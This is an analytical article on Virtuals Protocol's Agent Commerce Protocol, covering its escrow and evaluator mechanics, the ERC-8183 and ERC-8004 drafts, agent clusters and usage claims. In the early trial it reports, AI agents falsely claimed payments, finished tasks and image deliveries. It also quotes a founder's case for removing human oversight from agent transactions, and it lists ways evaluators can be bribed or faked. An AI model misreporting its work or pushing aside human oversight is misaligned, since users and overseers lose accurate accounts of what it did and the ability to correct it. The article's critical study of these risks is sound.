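# Virtuals Protocol's Agent Commerce Protocol and the attempt to build an economy of AI agents

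## Virtuals Protocol and its first attempts to make agents trade, 2024 to early 2025

Virtuals Protocol is a crypto company that runs a platform where people create AI agents and issue tradable tokens tied to them. An agent is software built on AI models that takes actions towards a goal, such as posting online or making payments. Since 2025, agents on the platform have also been able to hire and pay one another under the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a set of rules and blockchain programs that Virtuals first published in February of that year. The company presents ACP as the basis for an economy in which software does both the hiring and the work, and it has reported large totals for that economy. Much of the writing about ACP comes from the company, its investors and token holders, or publications that work with it. These sources document Virtuals' claims fairly well but are poor evidence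 of how much real trade took place.

### From game characters to a token launchpad

Jansen Teng and Wee Kee started Virtuals after an earlier crypto venture in gaming. Teng had studied at Imperial College London, where he met his co-founders, and had worked as a management consultant. In December 2021 he launched pathDAO, a fund for investing in games, according to the crypto publication Decentralised.co, which wrote its history of the company in collaboration with Virtuals. Axie Infinity, a game that paid players in its own token, was then at its peak, with 2.7 million daily players, mostly in the Philippines. The token later lost almost all its value, leaving people who had come to depend on it for income worse off than before. According to the same history, the founders concluded that the public should own shares in software that does work, because human labour could not scale the same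 way without exploitation.

Their first products were characters for games. The team put autonomous agents into Roblox, an online game platform, choosing it over Minecraft because it offered a shorter route to revenue. It also wrote research papers, including one on using video models in place of a conventional game engine. "The market didn't really care", Teng said in Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is building the co-ownership layer for AI agents* (2024), an interview in an AI newsletter. So the company turned to what he called "the speculation side", and in October 2024 it opened a launchpad where anyone could create an agent and sell a token linked to it. Teng described a flywheel in which a high token price drew in developers, whose agents supported more tokens, which drew in more developers.

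A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single party can secretly rewrite it. A wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key works like an account number, and whoever holds the private key can sign transfers out of the account. Teng's agents could control money because software can hold a private key, and a blockchain account, unlike a bank account, requires no proof of identity. A token is a unit that people can own and trade on the ledger. Some tokens, called stablecoins, are designed to stay worth one dollar, while others are worth whatever the next buyer will pay. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. It can provide escrow by locking a buyer's money until somebody accepts or rejects the work or a deadline passes.

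Buying an agent's token is different from buying its services, but both bring the agent money. One of Teng's examples was an agent that charges $100 to make a music video. A customer gets a video for the $100, while an investor who buys the agent's token gets something to resell at a price that depends on what other people expect. Every trade in the token carried a 1% fee that went to the agent's wallet, so an agent with no customers would still earn $10,000, the price of 100 videos, from $1 million of token trading.

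Virtuals had its own stake in this trading. New agent tokens start on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as more people buy. They trade against VIRTUAL, the company's own token, so interest in agents creates demand for VIRTUAL. Teng put revenue in the first month and a half at close to $35 million, with almost 80% of it in the agents' wallets, but did not say how much came from services and how much from trading fees. The agents' wallets also paid for running their AI models, so an agent could keep going with no customers. Teng considered this arrangement an advantage because developers could experiment without worrying about the bill.

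Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, observed at the time that most users treated Virtuals as a launchpad, and compared the speculative demand to that around Pump.fun, a site for issuing tokens. After ACP went live in June 2025, Teng still called the launchpad "our cash cow" in Cerebral Valley's interview *Virtuals is in pursuit of a true Agent-to-Agent Economy*. He put total trading in agent tokens at about $11 billion, while agents on ACP had earned $150,000 to $200,000 over the previous month.

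The launchpad had opened during a boom in AI-agent tokens, and prices fell sharply after January 2025. Decentralised.co writes that 94% of the agent tokens launched in early 2025 were pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a price and then sell. It also writes that only 1.7% of the tokens launched that year still traded actively after 30 days. It gives no source for either figure, but it wrote the article with Virtuals, which had little reason to exaggerate the damage.

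### The influencer and the meme generator

To earn income from services, agents needed customers, and Teng wanted many of those customers to be other agents. In December 2024 he counted about 20 agents on the platform that were different enough from one another to be interesting, and thought his vision of a society of agents needed between 100 and 1,000. The best known was Luna, a K-pop-themed agent with its own wallet. Luna paid human artists to draw graffiti of its character in cities around the world, according to Decentralised.co.

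In January and February 2025, Virtuals tried to have one AI agent buy from another. An autonomous influencer was to buy images from a meme generator and use them in its posts. Teng told Cerebral Valley that it took 20 to 30 tries to get one action to succeed. The agents hallucinated, meaning they confidently produced false output. Some treated unfinished tasks as finished, some proceeded as though a payment had gone through when no money had moved, and others reported delivering an image when the file was empty.

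Twenty to thirty tries for each success means a success rate of about 3% to 5%. A purchase takes several actions in a row, and if failures were independent, two successive actions would both work about once in 400 to 900 attempts, too rarely to support any trade. But Teng's recollection is weak evidence for anything more exact. He did not name either agent, identify the AI models behind them or say how many runs there were, so it is hard to tell how many of the failures came from the models and how many from the software around them. The figure also describes models from early 2025 and does not apply to current ones.

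Virtuals was already building ACP when the trial began, although Teng's later account reads as if the trial gave the company the idea. In December 2024 he had told Cerebral Valley that the company was building an "agent commerce protocol" so that agents could trade "without losing funds or getting scammed", and the trial then showed how badly such a protocol was needed.

Teng's description of Virtuals' agents in that earlier interview suggests how an error might persist. A high-level planner turns the agent's goal into a plan, and a low-level planner breaks the plan into actions. A working memory keeps the actions in order, while a long-term memory stores lessons, such as that a certain meme generator produces poor work. Each component is a language model with its own instructions. If the influencer had this design, which Teng does not say, a mistaken note that the image had been bought would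 pass from one component to the next as fact.

### What a payment record can fix

Teng compares these failures to the early internet, when computers struggled to exchange data without losses until engineers developed the TCP/IP rules. He says ACP should likewise "bring information loss to zero". The comparison fits only part of what went wrong. TCP resends missing or damaged packets of data, but it does not check whether a message such as "payment sent" is true.

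A shared record does handle agents' mistakes about money well. The program around the influencer doesn't have to rely on the language model to determine whether it has paid, since both that program and the meme generator's can look up the transfer on the blockchain. With escrow, the seller can also see that the buyer's money is locked in the contract before starting work, and the buyer can get it back if nothing arrives by the deadline. This only works if developers write the software so that the ledger's record takes precedence over the model's output, which is ordinary programming.

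The empty image is a harder case. A ledger can show that the seller submitted something at a certain time, but not that it was a picture. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), the draft Ethereum standard that later came out of ACP, has the contract record only a short reference to the work, such as a hash (a digital fingerprint computed from a file), and even an empty file has a hash. A few lines of code could catch the empty file before any money moves, but it takes judgement to decide whether a meme is the one the client ordered, or is any good.

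ACP gives that judgement to an evaluator, a party that decides whether the provider has done the job. The research firm Delphi Digital lists evaluation as the last of the protocol's four phases, after request, negotiation and transaction. If the evaluator is also a language model, it can make the same kind of mistake as the seller, and the contract will then pay out on a wrong verdict. A correct payment record on the blockchain also doesn't prevent poor decisions, such as the influencer overpaying or buying images its owner would never have wanted.

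### The case for taking people out

Teng saw reliable payment as a step towards removing people from transactions. He told Cerebral Valley that agents become more productive as human involvement falls, though he offered no data for this, and he called people "the bottleneck". He said that a person still makes the decision when two agents need to deal with each other, but that agents can now decide for themselves, so "there's no reason for humans to remain there".

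He did offer an economic argument for small, frequent payments. If one agent buys a thousand tasks from another and settles the bill at the end of the month, it might refuse to pay. If it pays in advance instead, it might never receive the work. A bulk agreement also ties the client to one supplier. If each small task carries its own small payment, neither side risks much, and the client can easily switch suppliers. Agents could then rearrange themselves into more efficient supply chains as prices and quality change. In such a system, it would not make sense for a person to approve every purchase, because approving a payment of a few cents would take more attention than the payment is worth.

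The argument is convincing for small, frequent and easily checked tasks, but it deals less well with errors. Teng assumes that agents can make their own decisions, yet in the same interview he describes agents that could not tell whether they had paid. A person looking at the empty image would have spotted the problem at once. A curve of productivity against human involvement also doesn't show who bears the loss when an agent gets something wrong.

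*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, also says that agents will trade too fast for a person to supervise each step, and calls the usual methods of keeping a human in the loop inadequate. But it treats this as a reason to build oversight in advance. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in the stock market, and warns that a failure in a market of agents could spread to the wider economy in the same way.

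The proposal has three tiers. AI overseers watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud or manipulation. Automated adjudicators take up the flagged cases and can freeze an account or transaction while they gather evidence. Human experts review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. The system depends on tamper-proof records and audit trails that investigators can read, so a ledger like the one Virtuals uses would be useful.

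A ledger does not settle who is liable, however. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of harm, including a fault in the underlying model, a fault in the software built around it, a malicious request from a user and an attack by another agent. In the case of the empty image, the record would show which wallet paid and which submitted the file, but not whether the loss should fall on the influencer's owner, the meme generator's developer or the company whose model produced the false report. The documentation for AP2, a separate protocol for payments by agents, similarly leaves open whether liability falls on the user, the developer, the merchant, the payment network or the firm that processes the payment. Tomašev and colleagues say that good records make the question tractable. For groups of agents that act together, they suggest new law modeled on corporate liability, which would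 hold the group liable as a single entity.

Nobody has tested the three-tier system at its intended scale, and AI overseers may share the blind spots of the agents they watch. Even so, the proposal lets people stop approving each payment without giving up the power to set limits, freeze funds and decide disputes, whereas Teng treats the two as one step. Teng's argument supports ending approval of each payment, at least for small sums, but gives no reason to give up the other powers. Giving them up is more dangerous when an agent has its own wallet, because a person who has lost money needs to find somebody who can be made to repay it.

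OpenAI has so far kept people much more involved in payments. Its ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, lets its agents buy things online, but users must approve every purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). Users also keep their card's protection in eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases to their agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Its disagreement with Teng is therefore partly about timing, though users would still set the limits.

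### Two protocols called ACP

In September 2025, seven months after Virtuals published its Agent Commerce Protocol, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the *Agentic* Commerce Protocol, also abbreviated ACP. OpenAI and Stripe's version connects shoppers with merchants. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT sends the order details to a merchant, who accepts or declines the order, charges the customer through an existing payment provider and ships the goods. The customer confirms each step. The process needs no blockchain, escrow contract or evaluator.

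OpenAI has since shifted the main purpose of its protocol from checkout to helping shoppers find and compare goods. By March 2026 it had found its first version of checkout inside ChatGPT too inflexible and was letting merchants use their own checkouts, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). It extended the protocol to carry product listings and promotions.

The full names do not reliably distinguish the two protocols either. ERC-8183, the draft standard based on Virtuals' design, is titled "Agentic Commerce", and Crapis and colleagues write in its abstract that it defines "the Agentic Commerce Protocol". Decentralised.co uses the same name for Virtuals' own system. The subject matter is a safer guide. Texts about jobs, escrow and evaluators concern Virtuals' protocol, while those about merchants, product feeds and checkout concern the one from OpenAI and Stripe.

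## How the protocol handles a job, from the 2025 paper to the 2026 Ethereum standard

Virtuals' February 2025 paper splits a job on ACP into request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation. The details below come second-hand from Delphi Digital's *Virtuals Agent Commerce Protocol*, a Four Pillars article, and foxgem's *Overview*, a digest of the paper that a developer generated with software.

### The four phases of the 2025 design

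A client first searches a registry where providers list their capabilities, their prices and the inputs they need. It sends the chosen provider a request in a standard format, signed with its wallet's private key so the provider can check which account sent it. The provider accepts or declines, and the request expires if the provider doesn't answer in time.

The two agents then negotiate the price, the deadline and the criteria for success. Both sign the terms, and the contract stores them onchain as a Proof of Agreement. Neither side can change the terms later, and an evaluator who has never dealt with either agent can use the terms to judge the work. This is easier when the terms are specific. An evaluator can readily see that a four-page report falls short if the terms call for ten pages and 20 sources, but must decide what "good" means if they ask only for "a good report on solar prices".

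In the transaction phase, the client's payment goes into escrow and the provider does the work. An evaluator agent then compares the work with the Proof of Agreement and signs a verdict, and the contract pays the provider or returns the money. Four Pillars lists evaluation before transaction, and *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, lists settlement as a separate phase, but in every account the contract releases the money only after the verdict. According to Four Pillars, evaluators earn a percentage of the payment.

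For a demonstration, Virtuals had five agents set up a lemonade stand, including a lawyer called Lexie, a farmer called Zestie and an evaluator of images. The lawyer and the farmer earned much more than the evaluators. Delphi Digital takes this as a sign that pay on ACP follows market demand, but a staged demonstration is weak evidence about demand. The low pay for evaluators is also worrying, because they decide every payment under ACP.

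### Evaluation in the working software

In practice, clients often evaluated the work themselves. In *ACP Plugin*, Virtuals Protocol's 2025 developer documentation, the buyer's agent evaluates what the seller submitted, and the sample code accepts everything. Virtuals also warned there that evaluation was incomplete in the first version, so a deliverable might not fully reach the client. Virtuals Protocol's *ACP Fund Transfer v2*, a redesign for jobs in which the provider handles the client's money, has a separate delivery phase and marks evaluation as optional.

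Weak evaluation also undermines the rankings that clients use to find a provider. Virtuals Protocol's software kit, the *ACP Python SDK*, can sort agents by success rate, which it calculates as successful jobs divided by successful plus rejected jobs. Expired jobs don't count, so a provider that never delivers can keep a high score as long as nobody rejects its work. A provider whose clients automatically approve everything gets a perfect score.

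Virtuals rewrote its software for ACP v2 in 2026. *ACP Node SDK v2* replaces the phases with events, such as the provider setting a price or the client funding the job. It also offers each agent's AI model only the actions that the agent's role allows at that point. A provider's model gets the option to submit work only after the client has funded the job. This guards against one failure from the meme generator trial, where agents went ahead as though a payment had gone through.

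The sample job for ACP v2 is also a meme purchase. A client orders a funny cat meme for 0.1 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) and names itself as the evaluator. As soon as the provider submits a link, the client's program approves the job with the comment "Looks good" without opening the link, so it would have paid for the empty image file too. The example runs on a test network, and developers have to write any real check themselves.

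### ERC-8183 as a minimal escrow

An ERC (Ethereum Request for Comments) proposes a common design for smart contracts, so that software written for one contract also works with others that follow the design. Davide Crapis and three co-authors, whose developer accounts link them to Virtuals, created ERC-8183 in February 2026. Virtuals worked on the design with the Ethereum Foundation's dAI team, according to Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer*. The proposal was still a draft in late November 2026.

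Mao and colleagues describe the standard's use in early 2026 as specific to Virtuals. Other developers have since built on it, mostly on test networks. For example, MARC's *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce* documents a version that encrypts payment amounts so that outsiders can't see them. Virtuals' own kit works with several Ethereum-compatible chains and has an adapter for Solana, a blockchain with a different design. Software support is weak evidence of adoption because it doesn't show that anyone on those chains is paying for work.

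Crapis and colleagues reduce ACP to what they consider its minimum. A client locks up money, a provider submits work, and a single evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid. Each party is a blockchain address, which may belong to a person, an agent or, in the evaluator's case, another smart contract. The client creates the job with a description, a deadline and an evaluator, and can add the provider later.

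A job is always in one of six states. The draft also speaks of four, because it groups completed, rejected and expired jobs together as "terminal". The possible moves are:

| From | To | Who can trigger it | What happens to the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Funded | Client | Goes into escrow |
| Open | Rejected | Client | None has moved yet |
| Funded | Submitted | Provider | Stays in escrow |
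| Funded | Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Submitted | Completed | Evaluator | Goes to the provider, minus any fee |
| Submitted | Rejected | Evaluator | Returns to the client |
| Funded or submitted | Expired | Anyone, once the deadline has passed* | Returns to the client |

*A platform may restrict this to the client, though the draft recommends letting anyone do it.

Suppose a client orders a report for 100 USDC on a platform that charges a 5% fee. The client puts the 100 USDC in escrow. The provider writes the report, delivers the file outside the blockchain and submits its hash to the contract. If the evaluator approves the report, the provider receives 95 USDC and the platform receives 5. If the evaluator rejects it, the client gets all 100 back, because the standard allows a platform fee only on completion. The client can also recover the full 100 if the deadline passes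 without a verdict. Blockchain transaction fees are extra.

The draft's sample contract code differs from its text in ways that could change these sums. The code can pay the evaluator a share on completion, so a 2% share would leave the provider with 93 USDC. It applies the fees in force when the evaluator approves the work, not when the client funds the job. A platform administrator could raise them to as much as 100% of the payment while the provider is working. The administrator can also replace the contract's code, so a provider has to trust the platform as well as the escrow.

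The client faces a similar problem with the price. According to the text, the client states the price it expects when it pays, and the payment fails if the price has changed. The sample code omits this check, so a provider could raise the price just before the payment goes through, limited only by the client's balance and the amount it has authorised the contract to take.

### Hooks and what the standard leaves out

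Platforms can add their own rules through hooks. A hook is a separate contract that the client chooses when creating the job, and it runs before and after most steps. It could, for example, block a provider with a poor record or save a rating once the evaluator approves the work. A faulty hook can freeze a job, but only until the deadline, because refunds for expired jobs bypass hooks.

Hooks can also introduce new risks. In an example from Crapis and colleagues, a client hires an agent to swap one token for another. The hook passes the client's capital to the provider as soon as the client funds the job, and the provider must deposit the new tokens before it can submit its work. But if the job expires or the evaluator rejects it, the recovery steps return only the service fee to the client. A provider that received 1,000 USDC to swap could do nothing, give up a fee of perhaps 5 USDC and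 keep the 1,000. A safer hook would require the provider to deposit collateral first.

The core standard has no Proof of Agreement. It stores a description written by the client and a price that either side can change until the client pays. A client can set both and fund the job before the provider has done anything, so the record may not show that the provider accepted the terms. But in the sample code, only the provider can set the price. Other bargaining takes place outside the contract. With Virtuals Protocol's command-line tool, *acp-cli*, agents can exchange messages before the provider proposes a price. Crapis and colleagues also sketch a bidding hook that checks that the winning provider signed a bid at that price.

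Payment is all or nothing by default. If the report is excellent apart from one wrong table, the evaluator can award the provider either 95 USDC or nothing, and a rejection is final. In the official discussion of Crapis and colleagues' draft, a developer of Alkahest, a competing escrow system, suggested letting a rejected job return to the funded state so that the provider could revise its work. The current draft doesn't allow this and has no appeals process.

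Other commenters objected to the title "Agentic Commerce" because the contract works the same way whether its users are people or AI agents. One wrote that, by the title's logic, an ordinary token transfer would be "agentic" whenever an AI started it. They have a point, because ERC-8183 is a general escrow standard, even though it was written for a particular market.

### How well escrow protects the provider

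Escrow protects the provider only if the client and the evaluator are different parties. Crapis and colleagues argue that the protection comes from the client being unable to withdraw the money alone after funding the job. But the standard lets the client also be the evaluator, which avoids the cost of a third party, and the job diagram for acp-cli shows the client approving or rejecting the work. A client that evaluates its own job could read the report, reject it, keep a copy and take back the 100 USDC.

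A provider can look up the evaluator's address before starting and decline the job if it matches the client's. But anyone can create a second wallet, so different addresses don't prove that the client and evaluator are different parties. The provider needs an evaluator it already has reason to trust.

If the evaluator doesn't respond by the deadline, the client can get its money back without rejecting the report, even though the provider delivered on time. The provider would lose just as much from an honest evaluator whose server fails as from a dishonest one. If the provider spends 60 USDC on data and AI models for each report and receives 95 USDC for each approved one, it needs payment for about 63% of its reports to break even.

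A single deadline covers both the provider's work and the evaluator's review. When a client orders a listed service through ACP v2, the software sets this deadline from the provider's advertised delivery time. If a provider promises a report within 60 minutes and submits it after 55, the evaluator has five minutes left to review it. In the sample code, the evaluator can still approve the work after the deadline if nobody has claimed the refund, so the outcome may depend on whether the approval or the refund claim arrives first.

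One alternative is to pay the provider unless somebody objects. A commenter on the draft by Crapis and colleagues favoured this default because disputes should be rare in a healthy market. Under ERC-8183, the provider bears the loss if the evaluator doesn't respond. The alternative would shift that loss to the client, who could end up paying for an empty file because the evaluator went offline. Either rule may be tolerable for small jobs. For larger ones, a separate deadline for the evaluator, with a backup if it misses it, would be fairer to both sides.

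### When the evaluator can't be trusted

Mao and colleagues identify four ways to corrupt evaluation:

- A provider bribes the evaluator to approve bad work.
- An attacker creates many fake evaluators to improve its chances of selection.
- One party secretly controls both the provider and the evaluator.
- An attacker substitutes its own evaluator while a platform is assigning one.

Substitution is mainly a risk on platforms that assign evaluators later, because in the core standard the client names the evaluator when creating the job. The list omits clients that act as their own evaluators, the most obvious danger for a provider.

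Automatic checks are the strongest remedy when a job has a definite test. A smart contract can confirm that the right tokens arrived or verify a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. Software can check little more than the page count of the 100 USDC report, and the rest takes judgement.

Several AI models can share that judgement. ThoughtProof, which builds evaluators for ERC-8183, had three models judge 100 test prompts and posted the results in the discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues. The models agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and on 40 of 50 difficult ones. Agreement doesn't show that they were right, and two of the three were almost equally strict, so the group may have provided less than three independent judgements. Mao and colleagues warn that models with a common weakness can all fail together.

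Another option is to make the evaluator deposit a stake, which it loses for misconduct. In the example, a provider with a worthless report gains 95 USDC if the evaluator approves it, so the provider could offer a bribe of up to that amount. If the platform catches half of all bribed evaluators, the stake would have to exceed 190 USDC to deter the largest bribe, and be larger still if it covered several jobs at once. A trustworthy person or program also has to decide whether the evaluator was wrong.

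Developers tried staked evaluators on a test network in spring 2026 and described the results in the discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues. In the third job, the evaluator's scoring system returned a confidence rating of "INSUFFICIENT" because the wallet under review had no history. The evaluator approved the job anyway, reasoning that it couldn't justify a rejection based on a score it didn't trust. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an evaluator has no way to abstain. In the trial system, it would also lose part of its stake if it let the job expire. This penalty protects providers from unresponsive evaluators, but it can also lead evaluators to approve jobs with little evidence.

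Fees can also bias the verdict, because the sample code for ERC-8183 pays evaluators only when they approve the work. The developer of the trial system proposed paying them for rejections too, but that would break the standard's rule against charging a fee on refunds. The proposed pay was only 0.02 USDC for a 5 USDC job, with estimated transaction costs of $0.01 to $0.05. At that rate, an evaluator would earn 0.40 USDC for judging the 100 USDC report, which is hardly enough for a careful reading.

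Mao and colleagues also suggest choosing a committee of evaluators at random. If each of three evaluators has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 2.8%. But if an attacker controls a third of a large pool through fake identities, that chance rises to about 26%. Three evaluators also cost roughly three times as much as one.

### Reputation records under ERC-8004

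Crapis and colleagues recommend a separate draft standard, ERC-8004, for reputation. It provides one registry for agents' identities, another for client feedback and a third for independent checks of agents' work. With acp-cli, a client can rate a completed job from one to five, and the rating goes onchain if the provider has registered. Evaluators could build a record in the same way, and the draft suggests counting an expired job against a client who failed to evaluate the work.

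Early records gave clients little to rely on. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. On Base, where Virtuals built its platform, only 15% of registered agents had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Of the reviewers there, 90.6% showed signs of belonging to coordinated groups of fake identities. Removing their reviews left 86.8% of rated agents with no valid feedback. Faking or ruining a reputation on Base cost a median of $0.0027. The registry for independent checks, which might have given stronger evidence, was not yet running on any of the three main networks. These figures cover all agents using ERC-8004, not only those on ACP.

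Even honest reviews may not deter an agent that can cheaply start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good record attracts more business, which gives it more to lose from cheating but also more to steal. If we ignore future income, stakes and the cost of effort, cheating pays better than honest work when (θ − f)v > k, where v is the money clients entrust to the agent, θ the share it can steal, f its fee rate and k the cost of starting again. For example, an agent that can steal everything, charges 5% and can start again for 100 USDC makes more by cheating once it handles more than about 105 USDC. Future income can still make honesty worthwhile if a good record takes long enough to rebuild. Stakes also help, but they raise the cost of honest work by tying up money.

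Accepting reviews only from paid jobs would make fake reviews more expensive, though not by much. The sample code doesn't require the client, provider and evaluator to be different parties. Someone who controls all three can complete a 100 USDC job for the 5 USDC platform fee plus transaction costs. For a job worth one cent, the fee would be a twentieth of a cent.

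## The media and hedge fund clusters and the public test of 2025

In the first half of 2025, Virtuals worked with selected developers on two groups of agents, which it called clusters, to show what agents could do with ACP. One was to work as a marketing agency and the other as an investment fund. Four Pillars compares this to Airbnb photographing early hosts' homes to show other hosts what a good listing looked like.

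### Why Virtuals wanted specialists

According to Four Pillars, the idea came out of the crash in agent tokens. Many of the agents launched in late 2024 tried to do everything themselves and did nothing especially well. Virtuals concluded that each agent should concentrate on one field and hire others for the rest. Tiger Research's *Virtuals Protocol*, a report that Virtuals partly funded, adds that agents have limited memory and computing capacity, so one that recommends restaurants can't also give legal advice. This argument is less convincing now that a single general-purpose model can do passable work in both fields. A specialist has to offer something more, such as private data or a well-tested tool.

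Neither report compares a cluster with a single agent on the same task. Research on trading offers some support for using several agents. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) cites one experiment in which a group of agents managed a crypto portfolio better than single agents. In another, design choices such as collaboration between agents affected profits more than the choice of language model. But researchers can design such a system as a whole, whereas agents on ACP come from different developers and charge one another.

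Those charges were large. According to *Virtuals Protocol* (Couture, 2025), a report that Virtuals commissioned from the research firm Fundstrat, 60% of the fee for a job went to the provider's wallet, 30% went towards buying and destroying the provider's own token, and 10% went to Virtuals. If a customer pays an agent 100 USDC and the agent spends the 60 USDC it receives on a subcontractor, the subcontractor's wallet gets 36 USDC. The token purchases may benefit the agents' owners if they hold those tokens. But an agent that does the whole job itself pays the charges only once, so a specialist has to be much better or cheaper to be worth hiring.

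### The Autonomous Media House

The media cluster included the K-pop-themed agent Luna, Acolyt, and a video agent called Steven SpAIelberg, later renamed Luvi. Bankless' *Virtuals Turns Up the Heat*, a spring 2025 article based on an interview with Teng, describes the cluster as an automated marketing agency "first focused on shilling tokens in classic crypto style", which means hyping them, often while standing to profit. The cluster's first planned work thus depended on the token speculation that Virtuals hoped to move beyond.

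Tiger Research describes how the agents would make a short video for Luna's fans. Alphakek plans a meme based on events in the crypto market, and an agent called MUSIC composes 8 to 15 seconds of background music. Luvi edits the material into a clip of 15 to 30 seconds for TikTok or Instagram. If Luna asks for something funnier, Alphakek exaggerates the expressions and MUSIC adds comic sound effects. In Four Pillars' description, the cluster finally registers the clip on Story Protocol, a blockchain for intellectual property, so that the clip's owner can earn money from it. Neither Tiger Research nor Four Pillars mentions a task for Acolyt.

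A customer would pay when submitting a request. The cluster would then divide the work among its members, and each agent would pay any others it hired. Neither Tiger Research nor Four Pillars gives prices or says how the members would share the customer's payment.

The best-documented result is a video that Tiger Research says Luna and Luvi made without human intervention. Tiger Research calls this proof that "agents can function as independent economic entities". The video is much weaker evidence than that, because it doesn't show whether Luna paid Luvi, whether a person picked the best of several attempts or whether any outside customer wanted the result. It also involved only two of the four agents in the production line.

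### The Autonomous Hedge Fund

The second cluster was built around Axelrod, an agent from a project called AIxVC. Axelrod would take customers' deposits and hire other agents to help invest them. Four Pillars divides the work as follows:

| Task | Agents |
|---|---|
| Assess the customer's appetite for risk, divide up the money and place trades | Axelrod |
| Suggest trades in large cryptocurrencies, using futures contracts with no expiry date | TRUST |
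| Suggest small tokens and memecoins to buy | AIXBT, Athena, Velvet Unicorn |
| Check a token's smart contract and blockchain activity for danger | Loky, WachXBT, BevorAI |
| Give a second opinion on a suggested trade | GigaBrain, SWARM, DegenC |
| Move deposits to wherever they earn the most interest ("yield farming") | Mamo |

For example, a customer might deposit 1,000 USDC. Axelrod passes 600 to Mamo and keeps 400 for trading. When AIXBT suggests a new token, Axelrod orders a contract check from BevorAI and a second opinion from GigaBrain, and buys the token only if both are favourable. The customer follows the results on a dashboard and can withdraw under the terms of each strategy.

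The customer would pay Axelrod, and Axelrod would pay the specialists. Couture's diagram of the cluster shows which agent requests what, but it omits prices, which matter a great deal for small accounts. If the suggestion and the two checks cost 1 USDC each, the 400 USDC trade must gain 0.75% for the customer to break even, ignoring Axelrod's own fee and trading costs.

The contract check could protect customers from a fraudulent token if Axelrod's software can't ignore a bad result. Second opinions are less useful if the agents rely on the same social media posts and similar language models. Public wallets let customers audit the fund but can also cost them money. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that other traders can anticipate the trades of an agent with a known wallet and buy first, which raises the price the agent pays.

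Several members were working standalone products. The day after ACP's launch, Bankless' *Virtual's ACP Propels DeFAI Momentum* listed Mamo as offering 6.5% a year on USDC and GigaBrain as offering trading signals and one-click trades. It also said many of the agents had been running before they joined ACP. This doesn't show that Axelrod hired them, and none of these accounts reports the fund's deposits, trades or returns.

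Bankless also described a third group, Virgen Capital, built by the team behind an agent called Vader. Analyst agents would research founders and markets, and a fund manager agent would invest in new tokens from Virtuals' own launchpad. The profits would go to people who locked up Vader's token. Even if this worked as planned, the group's income would come from rising token prices, not from selling services to customers.

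### From test network to public beta

ACP was running on a test network by 7 May 2025, when Alea Research's *The Operating System for Autonomous Agents* (2025) expected both clusters to launch later in the year. In its spring interview, Bankless instead reported that the clusters were "technically live on Base mainnet", where transactions involve real money, and that Virtuals was waiting for "a slot in the marketing calendar" before unveiling them. Teng later told Cerebral Valley that the live network opened to early adopters in June. The public beta followed on 3 July, according to RockawayX, a crypto investment firm. These accounts are consistent if Virtuals had put the software on the main network before it had many users.

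Teng told Bankless that only about 150 of the hundreds of projects launched through Virtuals had "a worthy enough product", and that only a handful had found a market. Many developers were building tools for people to use, although Virtuals had designed its platform for fully autonomous agents.

The beta was probably too limited for the hedge fund's main business. RockawayX mentions trades among the tasks customers could delegate, but also says Virtuals was still preparing the contract upgrades needed for token trading and yield farming through Butler, its agent for human customers. Customers could still use products such as Mamo directly.

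### How Butler brought in customers

Teng described ACP as "a deeply B2B concept", meaning it mainly served businesses dealing with one another. Ordinary people had no obvious way to use it. Butler let them type a request in plain language, then searched for a suitable agent or cluster, agreed terms and paid on their behalf. It created a wallet in the background, so customers didn't have to look after a recovery phrase. They still needed some VIRTUAL and a crypto wallet to connect. People could also tag Butler in posts on X, and in one promotion with Pudgy Penguins, a cartoon penguin brand, they could ask it for wholesome content.

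New marketplaces often struggle because buyers and sellers each wait for the other to arrive. Teng hoped Butler would solve this problem by bringing in human requests, giving agents work that would attract more developers. But a person who hires one agent through Butler isn't taking part in trade between independent agents, even if Butler technically makes the payment.

Virtuals also rewarded people for using ACP. Couture reports that active users would receive 3% of the supply of each new token launched under a scheme introduced in 2025, with each user's share based on their weekly usage. Anyone who expected those tokens to be worth more than the fees had a reason to place jobs they didn't need.

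Butler later moved to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model. Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol*, a customer case study, says that Butler could choose from more than 1,300 agents. In its example, a user tags Butler under a chart and asks for a trade based on the chart. Virtuals also used Gemini 3 Flash as one of its evaluators, so the model could repeat a misunderstanding from Butler's order when it judged the result.

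### What the usage figures measure

In his later 2025 interview with Cerebral Valley, Teng counted 60 to 70 active agents on ACP, mostly in trading and financial information. This was fewer than the 100 to 1,000 he had thought a society of agents needed, and less than 0.5% of the more than 17,000 launched on the platform. The network had handled over $40 million in volume. Agents had earned $150,000 to $200,000 in the previous month, or roughly $2,100 to $3,300 per active agent before running costs. A few agents may have earned most of this, and many almost nothing.

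The gap between volume and earnings is large even after allowing for the different periods. Five months at $200,000 a month would be $1 million, or 2.5% of the $40 million in volume. The gap is probably this large because volume included customers' capital as well as fees. Virtuals Protocol's *ACP Fund Transfer v2* describes a job in which a client sends Mamo tokens to invest. If a customer deposits 10,000 USDC and pays a fee of 10 USDC, volume can rise by 10,010 while the agent earns 10. Moving the same deposit again could add another 10,000 to volume without any new money.

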